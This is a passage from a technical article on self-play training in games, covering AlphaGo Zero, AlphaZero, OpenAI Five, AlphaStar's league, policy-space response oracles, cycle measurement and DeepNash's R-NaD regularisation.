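where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. The search visits a move more often when its results turn out better than the network's probabilities suggested, and less often when they turn out worse. The shares of visits therefore form a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which is usually much stronger than **p**. The program picked its move from **π**, finished the game and recorded the winner as *z*. Gradient descent then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

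l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

AlphaGo Zero's network is trained to minimise a loss with three terms. The first penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second, a cross-entropy, penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third, scaled by a constant c, discourages large weights. If the search divides its visits 70, 20 and 10 percent among three moves to which the network had given 40, 40 and 20 percent, the second term is 0.99. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the network matches the search.

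The second term does not depend on the result of the game. A good move in a lost game therefore becomes more likely if the search preferred it, whereas REINFORCE made it less likely. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces a better target. Silver and colleagues describe this as approximate policy iteration, after a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

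AlphaGo Zero's network trained on positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, it played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55 percent, it became the new best version and generated the next games, in batches of 25,000. A challenger no stronger than the best version would pass this test by luck about 2 percent of the time, so the test filtered out most false improvements and any sudden collapse. It could not filter out cycling, because in a cycle each policy beats the one before it.

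AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, and beat it 100–0 after 72 hours. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, which used almost the same method but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 percent expected from the ratings. Silver and colleagues write that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier work had suggested.

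### AlphaZero: no acceptance test

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the final article by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, lists the changes from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero continually updated a single network and generated games with the latest weights, without testing them against an earlier best version. It allowed for draws. It also stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight training positions for every one it played.

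Progress did not depend on the acceptance test. All of AlphaZero's independent training runs reached similar strength. In Go, the finished program won 61 percent of its games against the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, not the one that trained for 40 days. In shogi, it won 91.2 percent of its games against the champion program Elmo. In 1,000 chess games against the champion program Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6.

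An earlier report, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), describes a shorter Go run, which the table lists separately.

| System | Training | Match result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | About 3 weeks on human games, 1 day of policy self-play (1.28 million games), 1 week for the value network (30 million games) | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
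| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero in Go, 2017 report | 34 hours, 21 million games | 60–40 against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero in Go, final article | 13 days, 700,000 steps | 61% against the smaller AlphaGo Zero |

### Why an Elo curve cannot reveal a cycle

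The claim of smooth progress rests largely on curves of Elo ratings. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The formula makes A the favourite against B only if A's rating is higher than B's. No set of ratings can therefore describe a strategic cycle, in which A is the favourite against B, B against C and C against A, because A's rating would have to be higher than itself.

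Suppose the second of three networks beats the first in 75 percent of games, the third beats the second as often, and the first beats the third as often. If every pair plays equally many games, the best-fitting Elo ratings are equal and predict a 50 percent win rate in every match. If each network plays only its predecessor, each is rated about 190 points above the one before it, even though the first beats the third.

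Silver and colleagues knew about part of this problem. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, they added the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. The matches against separately built opponents are better evidence of progress. We would not expect a network that only cycled among its past policies to overtake AlphaGo Lee, Elmo or Stockfish, so the systems did make real progress. But smaller cycles could still have existed among successive versions, and one rating per version would not have revealed them. Checking for them requires playing many versions against each other and examining the full table of win rates.

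### Fluctuation in the open rebuilds

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, rebuilt AlphaZero for Go and trained it on 2,000 graphics processors for 16 days, over 20 million games. They rated saved versions of the program using both Elo and Nash averaging, which plays the versions against each other, finds an equilibrium mixture of them and scores each version against that mixture. Elo ratings from matches between consecutive versions rose almost steadily, and rose more when the researchers compared versions at shorter intervals. Nash averaging showed the program getting weaker at times, most clearly between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a decline the Elo curve did not show.

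They also tracked the program's win rate against three fixed opponents, versions of an earlier prototype ranging from advanced amateur to superhuman. The win rate trended upward against all three. The program drew level with the strongest after about a million steps and was winning 60 percent of their games by the end. But its strength varied a great deal along the way, even against the weaker opponents, and lowering the learning rate did not reduce the variation. In comparisons between saved versions, the best came from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million, and they chose it as their final model instead of the last version.

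The program had particular trouble with ladders, which are chases across the board in which each player's moves are almost forced. Beginners learn to read them within a few games. Tian and colleagues tested the program on 100 ladder positions throughout training. It improved, got worse after each cut in the learning rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in training, and searching four times as long reduced them but did not eliminate them. AlphaGo Zero also learned ladders surprisingly late.

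This evidence doesn't prove that the program cycled. The fluctuation could also come from the network partly forgetting one thing as it learns another, and the results on ladders support that explanation. But self-play in Go is generally not as "smooth" as the DeepMind curve.

Leela Zero, a volunteer project that pooled people's home computers, trained over several years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program KataGo, notes that Leela Zero at times trained on games from ELF OpenGo networks that were then stronger. Leela Zero eventually became much stronger than ELF OpenGo, but its improvement is therefore not evidence about self-play alone. The same paper rates KataGo against about every fifth Leela Zero network over most of that project's history, so KataGo faced opponents from outside its own training. But the tests mostly used pairings whose results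 were hard to predict from the ratings. A pairing with a predicted win rate of 99 percent was played about 1/25 as often as an even one. This estimates ratings efficiently but gives little chance to notice a weak old network that beats a strong new one.

### Possible reasons for the steady progress

No theorem guarantees convergence for the full system, which combines a neural network, limited search and a window of recent games. Researchers offer several explanations for its behaviour, some much better supported than others.

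Part of the explanation is a proven property of games of perfect information, such as Go. In these games, every position has an optimal value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly, and a player can achieve it without randomising. The best move in Go under perfect play depends only on the position and the history that determines which moves are legal, whereas the right move in rock-paper-scissors depends on what the opponent is likely to do.

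This makes self-play converge in the idealised tabular case mentioned earlier. In each round the program works out exactly how its current policy would finish the game from every position, then switches to the move with the best result. After one round it plays perfectly wherever one move remains, and after two rounds wherever two moves remain, because it now correctly judges the positions that follow. AlphaGo Zero's games ended after at most 722 moves, so 722 rounds would be enough.

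The real program visits a tiny fraction of positions, and each update to its network changes its play in many other positions. Tian and colleagues expected learning to spread backward from the end of the game, as in the idealised case, but found only a weak trend. The program learned moves 61 to 120 and 121 to 180 at almost the same rate, and the opening only a little later.

Imperfect players can still form a strategic cycle in a game with perfect information and no randomness. Suppose program A can force a kind of fight that program B mishandles, B can force one that program C mishandles, and C can force one that A mishandles. A program that learned to handle all three fights would escape this cycle permanently, whereas in rock-paper-scissors no fixed move is safe. But a network that forgot how to handle one fight while learning another could keep cycling.

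The second candidate is the search, and experiments have tested parts of it. Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero network played its most likely move and had a rating of 3,055, so search added more than 2,100 points. Even for Tian and colleagues' final model, doubling the number of simulations added about 200 points, so the network could still learn from the search. *ELF OpenGo* also reports a change that trained the value output much faster than the move probabilities. Play reached roughly strong amateur level and then improved extremely slowly, probably because the network was learning so little from the search's choice of moves.

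These experiments show that search makes the program stronger and that the move probabilities from search are a valuable training target. They do not isolate the effect of search on cycling, which would require two runs that differ only in whether training uses search. Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero can't isolate it either, because the network, the opponents, the human data and the length of training also changed.

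Search plausibly helps because it looks for the opponent's better replies before selecting a move. A policy gradient rewards whatever beats the current opponent, including moves that work only because the opponent replies badly. Silver and colleagues cite a proof that a standard form of tree search converges to perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit.

With 1,600 simulations, however, the search depends on the same network it is meant to correct. If the network gives an untried move a probability of one in 10,000, and the constant in the bonus formula is 1.5, the value Tian and colleagues used, the move's bonus reaches only 1.5 × 0.0001 × √1600 = 0.006. An untried move starts with an average result of 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the search never tries this one if another move averages more than 0.006. During training, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the probabilities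 so that it would sometimes try such moves, but only at the current board position, not deeper in the tree.

Mixing games from recent versions may explain why AlphaGo Zero kept improving, but this is a conjecture. Its training window of 500,000 games covered the latest 20 batches of self-play, which should keep the network from adapting too closely to its newest games. This is a weaker safeguard than AlphaGo's pool of opponents, because every game in the window was one version playing itself. The newest network trained on old games but never had to beat earlier versions, apart from the one it faced in the acceptance test. The window also dropped older games, and by the end of the 40-day run it held less than 2 percent of the run's games.

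The open rebuild indirectly supports the idea that variety matters. Early in training, Tian and colleagues' network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games became less diverse. They corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins. Much later, training became unstable when they tried a very low learning rate, and they suspected that nearly identical networks were producing nearly identical games. They did not compare training with and without a mixture of versions.

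Another conjecture is that Go mainly rewards general skill, so a change that helps against one opponent usually helps against the others. The similar trends against Tian and colleagues' three fixed opponents fit this, as do the wins against programs that learned in other ways. But all these opponents were built to play well in general, and none was trained to beat the particular system it faced. The section on StarCraft II and Dota 2 discusses how skill and cycles can coexist in one game.

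None of the three DeepMind systems faced a newly trained opponent in the published evaluations. Timbers and colleagues' attack, described earlier, succeeded against a copy of AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that this copy, with 800 simulations per move, was at least as strong as a top-300 human player and at most slightly stronger than the best. So a network could complete the full AlphaZero training, reach that strength and still lose to an opponent built to exploit it. KataGo later provided a clearer example.

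### What later builders kept

Many of the original components turned out to be optional. AlphaGo Zero did not use human games, and AlphaZero also dropped the acceptance test and board symmetries. Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with each of these two methods, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method won 100–0. They had expected it to win because AlphaZero's method does not wait for evaluations and so completes more training in the same time. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that one architecture could master three games with such different patterns of moves.

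The cost of building such a program has fallen too. In an interview with Dwarkesh, Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with AI coding tools, says such a project costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing power. He credits KataGo with a 40-fold cut in the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch.

The search target remains after all this simplification, and Dwarkesh considers it the main contrast with language models. When a language model writes 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reaches a right answer, a simple policy gradient method has to assign credit among them. AlphaGo Zero's search provides a target at every move, which Dwarkesh calls strictly better than the network's own choice. Silver and colleagues' claim was closer to "usually better", and errors in the network can make the search wrong. Still, a learner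 with such a target can find out how to improve without having to beat its latest opponent.

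## StarCraft II and Dota 2: training against a population of past opponents

AlphaZero generated its training games by playing its newest network against itself. The teams that trained AI to play StarCraft II and Dota 2, two competitive video games, judged this method too risky for their own systems.

Go players take turns and see the whole board. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players act simultaneously and see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to commit to a plan before knowing the opponent's. In StarCraft, an early attack tends to beat all-out economic growth, which tends to beat heavy early defence, which tends to beat the early attack. The right choice depends on what the opponent is likely to do, as in rock-paper-scissors.

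Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, note that strategic cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, where an agent that beats its previous version has not necessarily improved. The StarCraft II and Dota 2 systems both learned by forms of policy gradient and, unlike AlphaGo, had no tree search to correct their mistakes.

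### OpenAI Five: one game in five against the past

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five controlled a whole team with five copies of one network, which chose actions about 20,000 times per game. OpenAI restricted play to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system whose latest version played itself in 80 percent of training games and an older version in the other 20 percent. The games against older versions were meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which the system forgets how to handle most opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor.

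Every stored version *i* has a quality score qᵢ, and the program picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power qᵢ. Every 10 iterations the current version joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If an old version wins a game, its score stays the same. If it loses, its score falls:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of stored versions. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for the fact that frequently chosen versions have more chances to lose. On average, each game against the past lowers a version's score by 0.01/N times the current version's win rate against it. A version that always loses therefore sinks at the same rate however often the program picks it, while one that still wins sometimes sinks more slowly and takes a growing share of the games. Early in training, when the system improved quickly, old versions soon dropped out of use. Later the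 program drew opponents from much further back.

Training OpenAI Five took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, the equivalent of running a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for 770 days. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative play could exploit it. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for OpenAI Five, but its win rate without them is still 99.0 percent. However, four days gave people little time to find and practise a weakness, and a network trained to exploit it would be a harder test.

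Berner and colleagues give a reason for the 80–20 split but report no measurement of its effect. They acknowledge settling many details without full ablations, which are runs that remove or change one component to see what it contributes.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind did run such comparisons for AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft II system. In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races, gathers resources and builds an army. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained networks to imitate 971,000 games played by people. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 percent of ranked players. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitating network, which served as a reference policy.

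DeepMind then trained twelve networks at the same time in what it called a league. It regularly saved a frozen copy of each network, and by the end the league held almost 900 of these copies.

| Learner | Number | Opponents | Restarts from the imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
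| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, with some games against their older versions while it wins less than 20% | After every saved copy |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | With 25% probability after every saved copy |

If there are no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, the main agents spend that 15 percent on self-play.

A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it may rely on a trick that any other opponent would punish. A frozen copy of the exploiter then joins the league, where the main agents face it repeatedly until they can counter the trick. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat.

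For games against past players, Vinyals and colleagues replaced the uniform draw of fictitious play with prioritized fictitious self-play. If the learner beats player B with probability x_B, it meets B with probability

f(x_B) / (sum of f(x_C) over all candidates C)

The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger exponent *p* concentrates the games more on the hardest opponents. Suppose a main agent beats three old players in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, and *p* is 2. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in 1, 28 and 71 percent of these games. It plays none of them against a player it always beats. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near their own level. In the example, the shares become 18, 50 and 32 percent.

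The default weighting pushes the learner to prepare for the opponent it has most trouble beating. If opponents were drawn uniformly from 900 players, a main agent could lose every game to one exploiter with little effect on its average win rate.

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a reduced setting, with one map, one race and no exploiters. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519. An even mixture of self-play and prioritized play against past versions reached 1,540, a gap small enough to predict an almost even match. But plain self-play forgot more about how to beat past versions, which the ratings don't show. Its lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixture.

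Playing only against past opponents prevented forgetting about as well but made learning much slower. Ratings were 1,273 with prioritized play and 1,143 with opponents drawn uniformly. Drawing opponents uniformly wastes games on those the learner already beats almost every time.

Adding exploiters raised the rating much more than changing how opponents were drawn. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540, those with main exploiters 1,693, and those with both kinds 1,824. However, the test opponents may have favoured the full league, because they included 40 early players from another full league run. The larger leagues also contained more learners, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

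In the full-scale run, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the official server. The league's internal matches are better evidence about cycling. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles of three players in the league in which each beats the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that involve at least one exploiter and about 200 that involve only main agents. Only a quarter of the learners were main agents, which explains only a small part of this 15,000-fold difference. StarCraft therefore has many cycles, but the main agents mostly kept improving, and newer ones consistently beat older ones.

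The league also included a version of the fresh-opponent test, since main exploiters kept restarting and training against the current main agents. The exploiters' ratings fell over time, which suggests that weaknesses became harder to find. But those ratings came from games against the whole league, so they don't show how often the exploiters beat the main agents. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue specific goals are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's were, so the original exploiters probably missed some. AlphaStar also played people from anonymous accounts, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this did not measure how well an opponent could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

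### Policy-space response oracles

The league is an elaborate relative of a general method, policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out as a loop:

1. Start with a small set of policies, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
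3. Use the table to compute a probability for each stored policy. This mixture is called the meta-strategy.
4. Train a new policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, drawing its opponent from the mixture before every game.
5. Add the new policy to the set and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the training method. Putting all the probability on the newest policy gives plain self-play, and spreading it equally over past policies gives fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives an older algorithm called double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game if every new policy is an exact best response.

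Suppose the set holds three policies, and the table shows the average payoff to the row player.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In equilibrium, a player chooses A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. A gains 0.2 against B and loses 0.4 against C, so against that mixture it earns 0.2 × ⅓ − 0.4 × ⅙ = 0. B and C also earn zero against it.

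The next policy, D, trains against this mixture. Suppose it earns 0.1 against A and 0.3 against B but loses 0.3 to C. Its average payoff is 0.1 × ½ + 0.3 × ⅓ − 0.3 × ⅙ = 0.1, so the old mixture was exploitable by at least 0.1 in each seat. Once D is added to the table, the equilibrium mixture is half D, a quarter B and a quarter C. A loses 0.1 on average to this new mixture, so it gets no probability, but it stays in the table and can return to the mixture if a later policy is weak against it.

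If the only training opponent had been C, the newest policy, training could have produced another policy like B, which would have beaten C by a wide margin without adding a new strategy.

The loop has found an equilibrium when no new policy can earn more than zero against the mixture. In rock-paper-scissors this requires all three moves. Lanctot and colleagues give the game as an example of the worst case, in which the method has to list every strategy. They cite evidence that in many larger games the method needs only a small fraction of the strategies.

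Training against an equilibrium mixture can also leave a new policy weak against stored policies that have zero probability in the mixture, because it never trains against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every stored policy a small minimum probability. This doesn't help with strategies that haven't been stored yet. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a table with only Rock and Paper, Paper looks like the better player, and the table contains no information about Scissors.

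### Splitting a table into skill and cycles

A payoff table can also be used to measure how cyclic a set of players is. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, split it into a transitive part, which a single rating per player can describe, and a cyclic part, which contains everything else. Write aᵢⱼ for player *i*'s win rate against player *j* minus one half. Player *i*'s rating is its average over all *n* players, with itself included as zero:

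rᵢ = (aᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₙ) / n

The split is then

aᵢⱼ = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cyclic part. For each player the cyclic parts add up to zero, so any advantage over one opponent is balanced by disadvantages against others.

Their example of a real cycle comes from Go and involves two AlphaGo variants that DeepMind tested in 2016, one with the value network and one with the policy network, and an independent program called Zen. The averages are 0.033 for the value variant, 0.100 for the policy variant and −0.133 for Zen.

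| Pairing | Win rate of the first player | Minus one half | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value variant against policy variant | 70% | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| Policy variant against Zen | 100% | 0.500 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| Zen against value variant | 60% | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

With three players, the cyclic part is the same size for every pairing. Here it is large enough to reverse the winner predicted by the ratings in two of the three pairings. The ratings alone imply that the policy variant beats the value variant in 57 percent of games, but it won 30 percent. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs got the same two pairings wrong. So programs can form strategic cycles even in a game of perfect information, although these were variants with different components, not successive versions from one self-play run.

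Balduzzi and colleagues normally apply the split to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because the transitive part then matches Elo. The example uses plain win rates because a win rate of 100 percent has infinite log-odds.

The cyclic part can be above zero even when no cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60 percent of games. There is no cycle, but the formula gives a cyclic part of 0.033, because additive ratings would require A to beat C more often than it beats B. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes this distinction in its subtitle, which describes real-world games as transitive but not additive. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* gives a more extreme example, in which a related method splits a fully transitive game into two cyclic parts and nothing else.

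### The spinning-top hypothesis

The number of past opponents a learner needs presumably depends on how many cycles exist at its level of play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat each other in cycles. In such games, very few strategies lose to everything, many mediocre ones have different strengths and weaknesses, and the variety shrinks again near perfect play.

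"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have enormous cycles of strategies at intermediate skill levels. In Go, two players can use their early moves as a code to tell each other which strategy they are following, then look up who is supposed to win and let that player win. This makes any pattern of wins and losses possible, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies lose on purpose, so we can infer little from the proof about the cycles that a learner trying to win would meet.

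They used experiments for that. They built about 1,000 players for each of eight small games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The players used standard search methods at different depths with different random seeds, and some tried to lose. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of AlphaStar's 900 league players.

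They sorted each table by Nash clustering, which finds the equilibrium mixture of all the players, removes the players in that mixture as the top cluster, and repeats with the rest. A cluster's rank measures skill, and its size measures how many different players are needed at that level to avoid being exploited. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middle skill levels.

Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. They started with the weakest players in the table and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which depended on the game, reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. A single opponent was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population size was enough in a purely cyclic game.

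A theorem about an idealised game explains the pattern. Suppose the strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If each new policy must beat every member of the population, new policies can stay in the same layer only until the population covers it, and then they have to move up. A population that starts below the widest layer must be as large as that layer, but one that starts above it needs only as many members as the lowest layer it still occupies, and that number shrinks as play improves.

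Good starting points can therefore substitute for a large population. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating people and using tree search both place a learner in the upper, narrower part of the spinning top. This could explain how AlphaZero trained without old opponents. It started from random weights, so its search would have had to keep it out of the widest part almost from the start. This remains a conjecture for Go on a full-size board, since the largest Go board in the study was 4×4.

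The main limit of the evidence is that it describes only the sampled players, which came from particular methods. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the StarCraft table shows the geometry induced by AlphaStar's training, which is not necessarily the geometry of the game. Even the narrow bottom there comes from the training, in which all the later players learned to beat AlphaStar's earliest ones, so the earliest lose to everyone. The narrow top may also be partly a result of sampling. None of the search-based players was built to defeat one particular strong player, so these tables would not include an opponent like the one Timbers and colleagues trained against their AlphaZero copy.

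The hypothesis also gives no way to choose a population size in advance. Finding the widest layer requires working through the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) tested the idea on records of human games. Cycles were common among players rated 1300 to 1700, but the population size needed for training to converge did not always match the size of the largest cluster.

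### Recent population methods and their cost

Researchers still train programs against a mix of recent copies and a varied pool of opponents. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing program draws 75 percent of its opponents from about 55 earlier versions of itself and the rest from 20 fixed policies, four of which trained alone for speed and drive aggressively. The fixed policies create situations that self-play would miss because a learner's past versions tend to share its habits. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AlphaStar's prioritized selection of opponents as a way to avoid both forgetting and wasted games.

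The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) makes use of cycling. Its style of play changes during training, and it practices exploiting flawed opponents by playing against a long history of its old versions.

Training with varied teammates does not always help in cooperative games. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) rotated teammates with different network designs and training methods, and found no significant improvement over training each player independently. Teammates have no incentive to look for a player's weaknesses, so this result is weak evidence about zero-sum training.

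The computing needed to train against a population varies widely. OpenAI Five only had to store old versions of itself and play a fifth of its games against them. AlphaStar trained 12 learners for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's tensor processing units, or 384 chips in all. Three quarters of those chips trained exploiters that DeepMind never intended to use as the final player. A full payoff table for 900 players has about 400,000 pairings, each of which takes many games to estimate. With language models, every stored opponent is a large model, so a small pool, such as the several defender models in GPT-Red, is more practical.

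Policy-space response oracles also need a lot of training because each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) point out in *DiffFP* that developers with a limited budget cut this training short and fill the population with half-trained policies, and that each added member helps less. They train a network to represent the average strategy and have each player learn against it. They report that in simulated racing and pursuit games this converges up to three times as fast as standard reinforcement learning. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the number of games needed to train each response, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read.

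## Stratego: making the current policy settle

Training against a population keeps a learner from forgetting how to beat old opponents. Developers can also change the learning rule so that the newest policy stops cycling. DeepMind tried this on Stratego, a board game in which two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10-by-10 grid and try to capture the other's Flag. A player learns an enemy piece's rank only when it meets one of their own in battle. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) count more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker.

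Good play in Stratego has to be unpredictable. A player who advances only strong pieces shows the opponent which ones to avoid, but a player who bluffs too often by advancing weak pieces loses them when the opponent attacks. How often to bluff depends on how often the opponent expects it, so we would expect plain self-play to cycle, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The most successful poker programs computed strategies over all the hands a player might hold, which is impossible in Stratego because a player's pieces can be arranged in 10³³ ways.

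DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, learned Stratego from scratch by playing against itself and used no search. Its core algorithm is Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD.

### Three repeated steps

R-NaD gives each player a reference policy ρ and repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player pays a penalty for departing from its reference policy.
2. Train both players until their policies stop changing.
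3. Make those policies the new references and return to step 1.

If player 1 has the policy π₁ and picks move *a*, and player 2 has the policy π₂ and picks move *b*, player 1's changed reward is

r₁ − λ log(π₁(a)/ρ₁(a)) + λ log(π₂(b)/ρ₂(b))

where r₁ is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the pull. The first logarithm penalises player 1 for a move that it now plays more often than its reference does, and rewards it for one that it plays less often. The second hands player 1 whatever player 2 pays, which keeps the game zero-sum. Player 1's own move doesn't affect that term, so it doesn't change which move is best.

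In rock-paper-scissors, let D be the players' total KL divergence from the uniform mixture, which stays constant under the smooth version of multiplicative weights. If both references are the uniform mixture, the penalty makes D change at the rate

dD/dt = −λ(D + D′)

where D′ is the same total with each KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. Neither D nor D′ can be negative, so D shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). The payoffs keep carrying the players around while the penalty draws them in, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. With λ = 0.2, a lap close to the equilibrium takes about 10.9 units of time and leaves the players at 11 percent of their previous distance.

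The policy also spirals inward when the reference is not an equilibrium, but it then settles at a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium, which is why R-NaD needs the third step. The table shows the policy at which training settles in each round, starting from a reference that plays Rock half the time, with λ = 0.2.

| Round | Rock, Paper, Scissors (%) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
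| First reference | 50.0, 25.0, 25.0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 35.0, 36.6, 28.4 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 32.0, 34.9, 33.0 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 32.9, 33.3, 33.8 | 0.010 |

Each round cuts the distance from equilibrium by about two thirds. A stronger pull makes the inner spiral converge faster but holds the players closer to the old reference. With λ = 1, a round would cut the distance by only about 13 percent.

In Stratego, DeepNash only approximated the second step, because it updated its neural network for a set number of training steps before replacing the reference. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that DeepNash won more than 97 percent of its games against existing Stratego programs and 84 percent against expert players on Gravon, an online platform where it ranked in the all-time top three.

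Google DeepMind also states that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. The match results are only weak evidence for this, because the opposing programs were not built to exploit DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues also judge that the best human players remained stronger.

### A fixed reference needs small steps

Magnetic mirror descent keeps the same reference throughout training. For a game with a payoff table, Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, writes its update as

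new log π(a) = [log π(a) + ηq(a) + ηλ log ρ(a)] / (1 + ηλ) + constant

where q(a) is the expected payoff of move *a*, η is the step size, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Leal uses the same update for R-NaD, which differs only in resetting ρ to the current policy from time to time.

With a fixed reference, the policy settles at a regularized equilibrium, the best compromise between winning and staying close to the reference. In the example above, it would stop after the first round, with an exploitability of 0.13. Weakening the pull moves this stopping point closer to the true equilibrium, but a weak pull may not overcome the overshoot that finite steps cause. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, with a uniform reference and both players holding the same mixture, one update multiplies the squared distance by

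(1 + η²/3) / (1 + ηλ)²

The numerator is the outward drift of multiplicative weights, and the denominator is the inward pull. With η = 1 and λ = 0.2, the result is 0.93, so the players move inward. With λ = 0.1, it is 1.10, so they spiral outward. A λ above η/6 is always enough to move them inward here, so a developer can safely weaken the pull only by also reducing the step size η.

Leal found a similar limit in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Weakening a fixed pull moved the policy toward the expected equilibrium at first, but exploitability rose sharply once the pull's strength fell below about 0.2.

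### Ataraxos and the pull that fades

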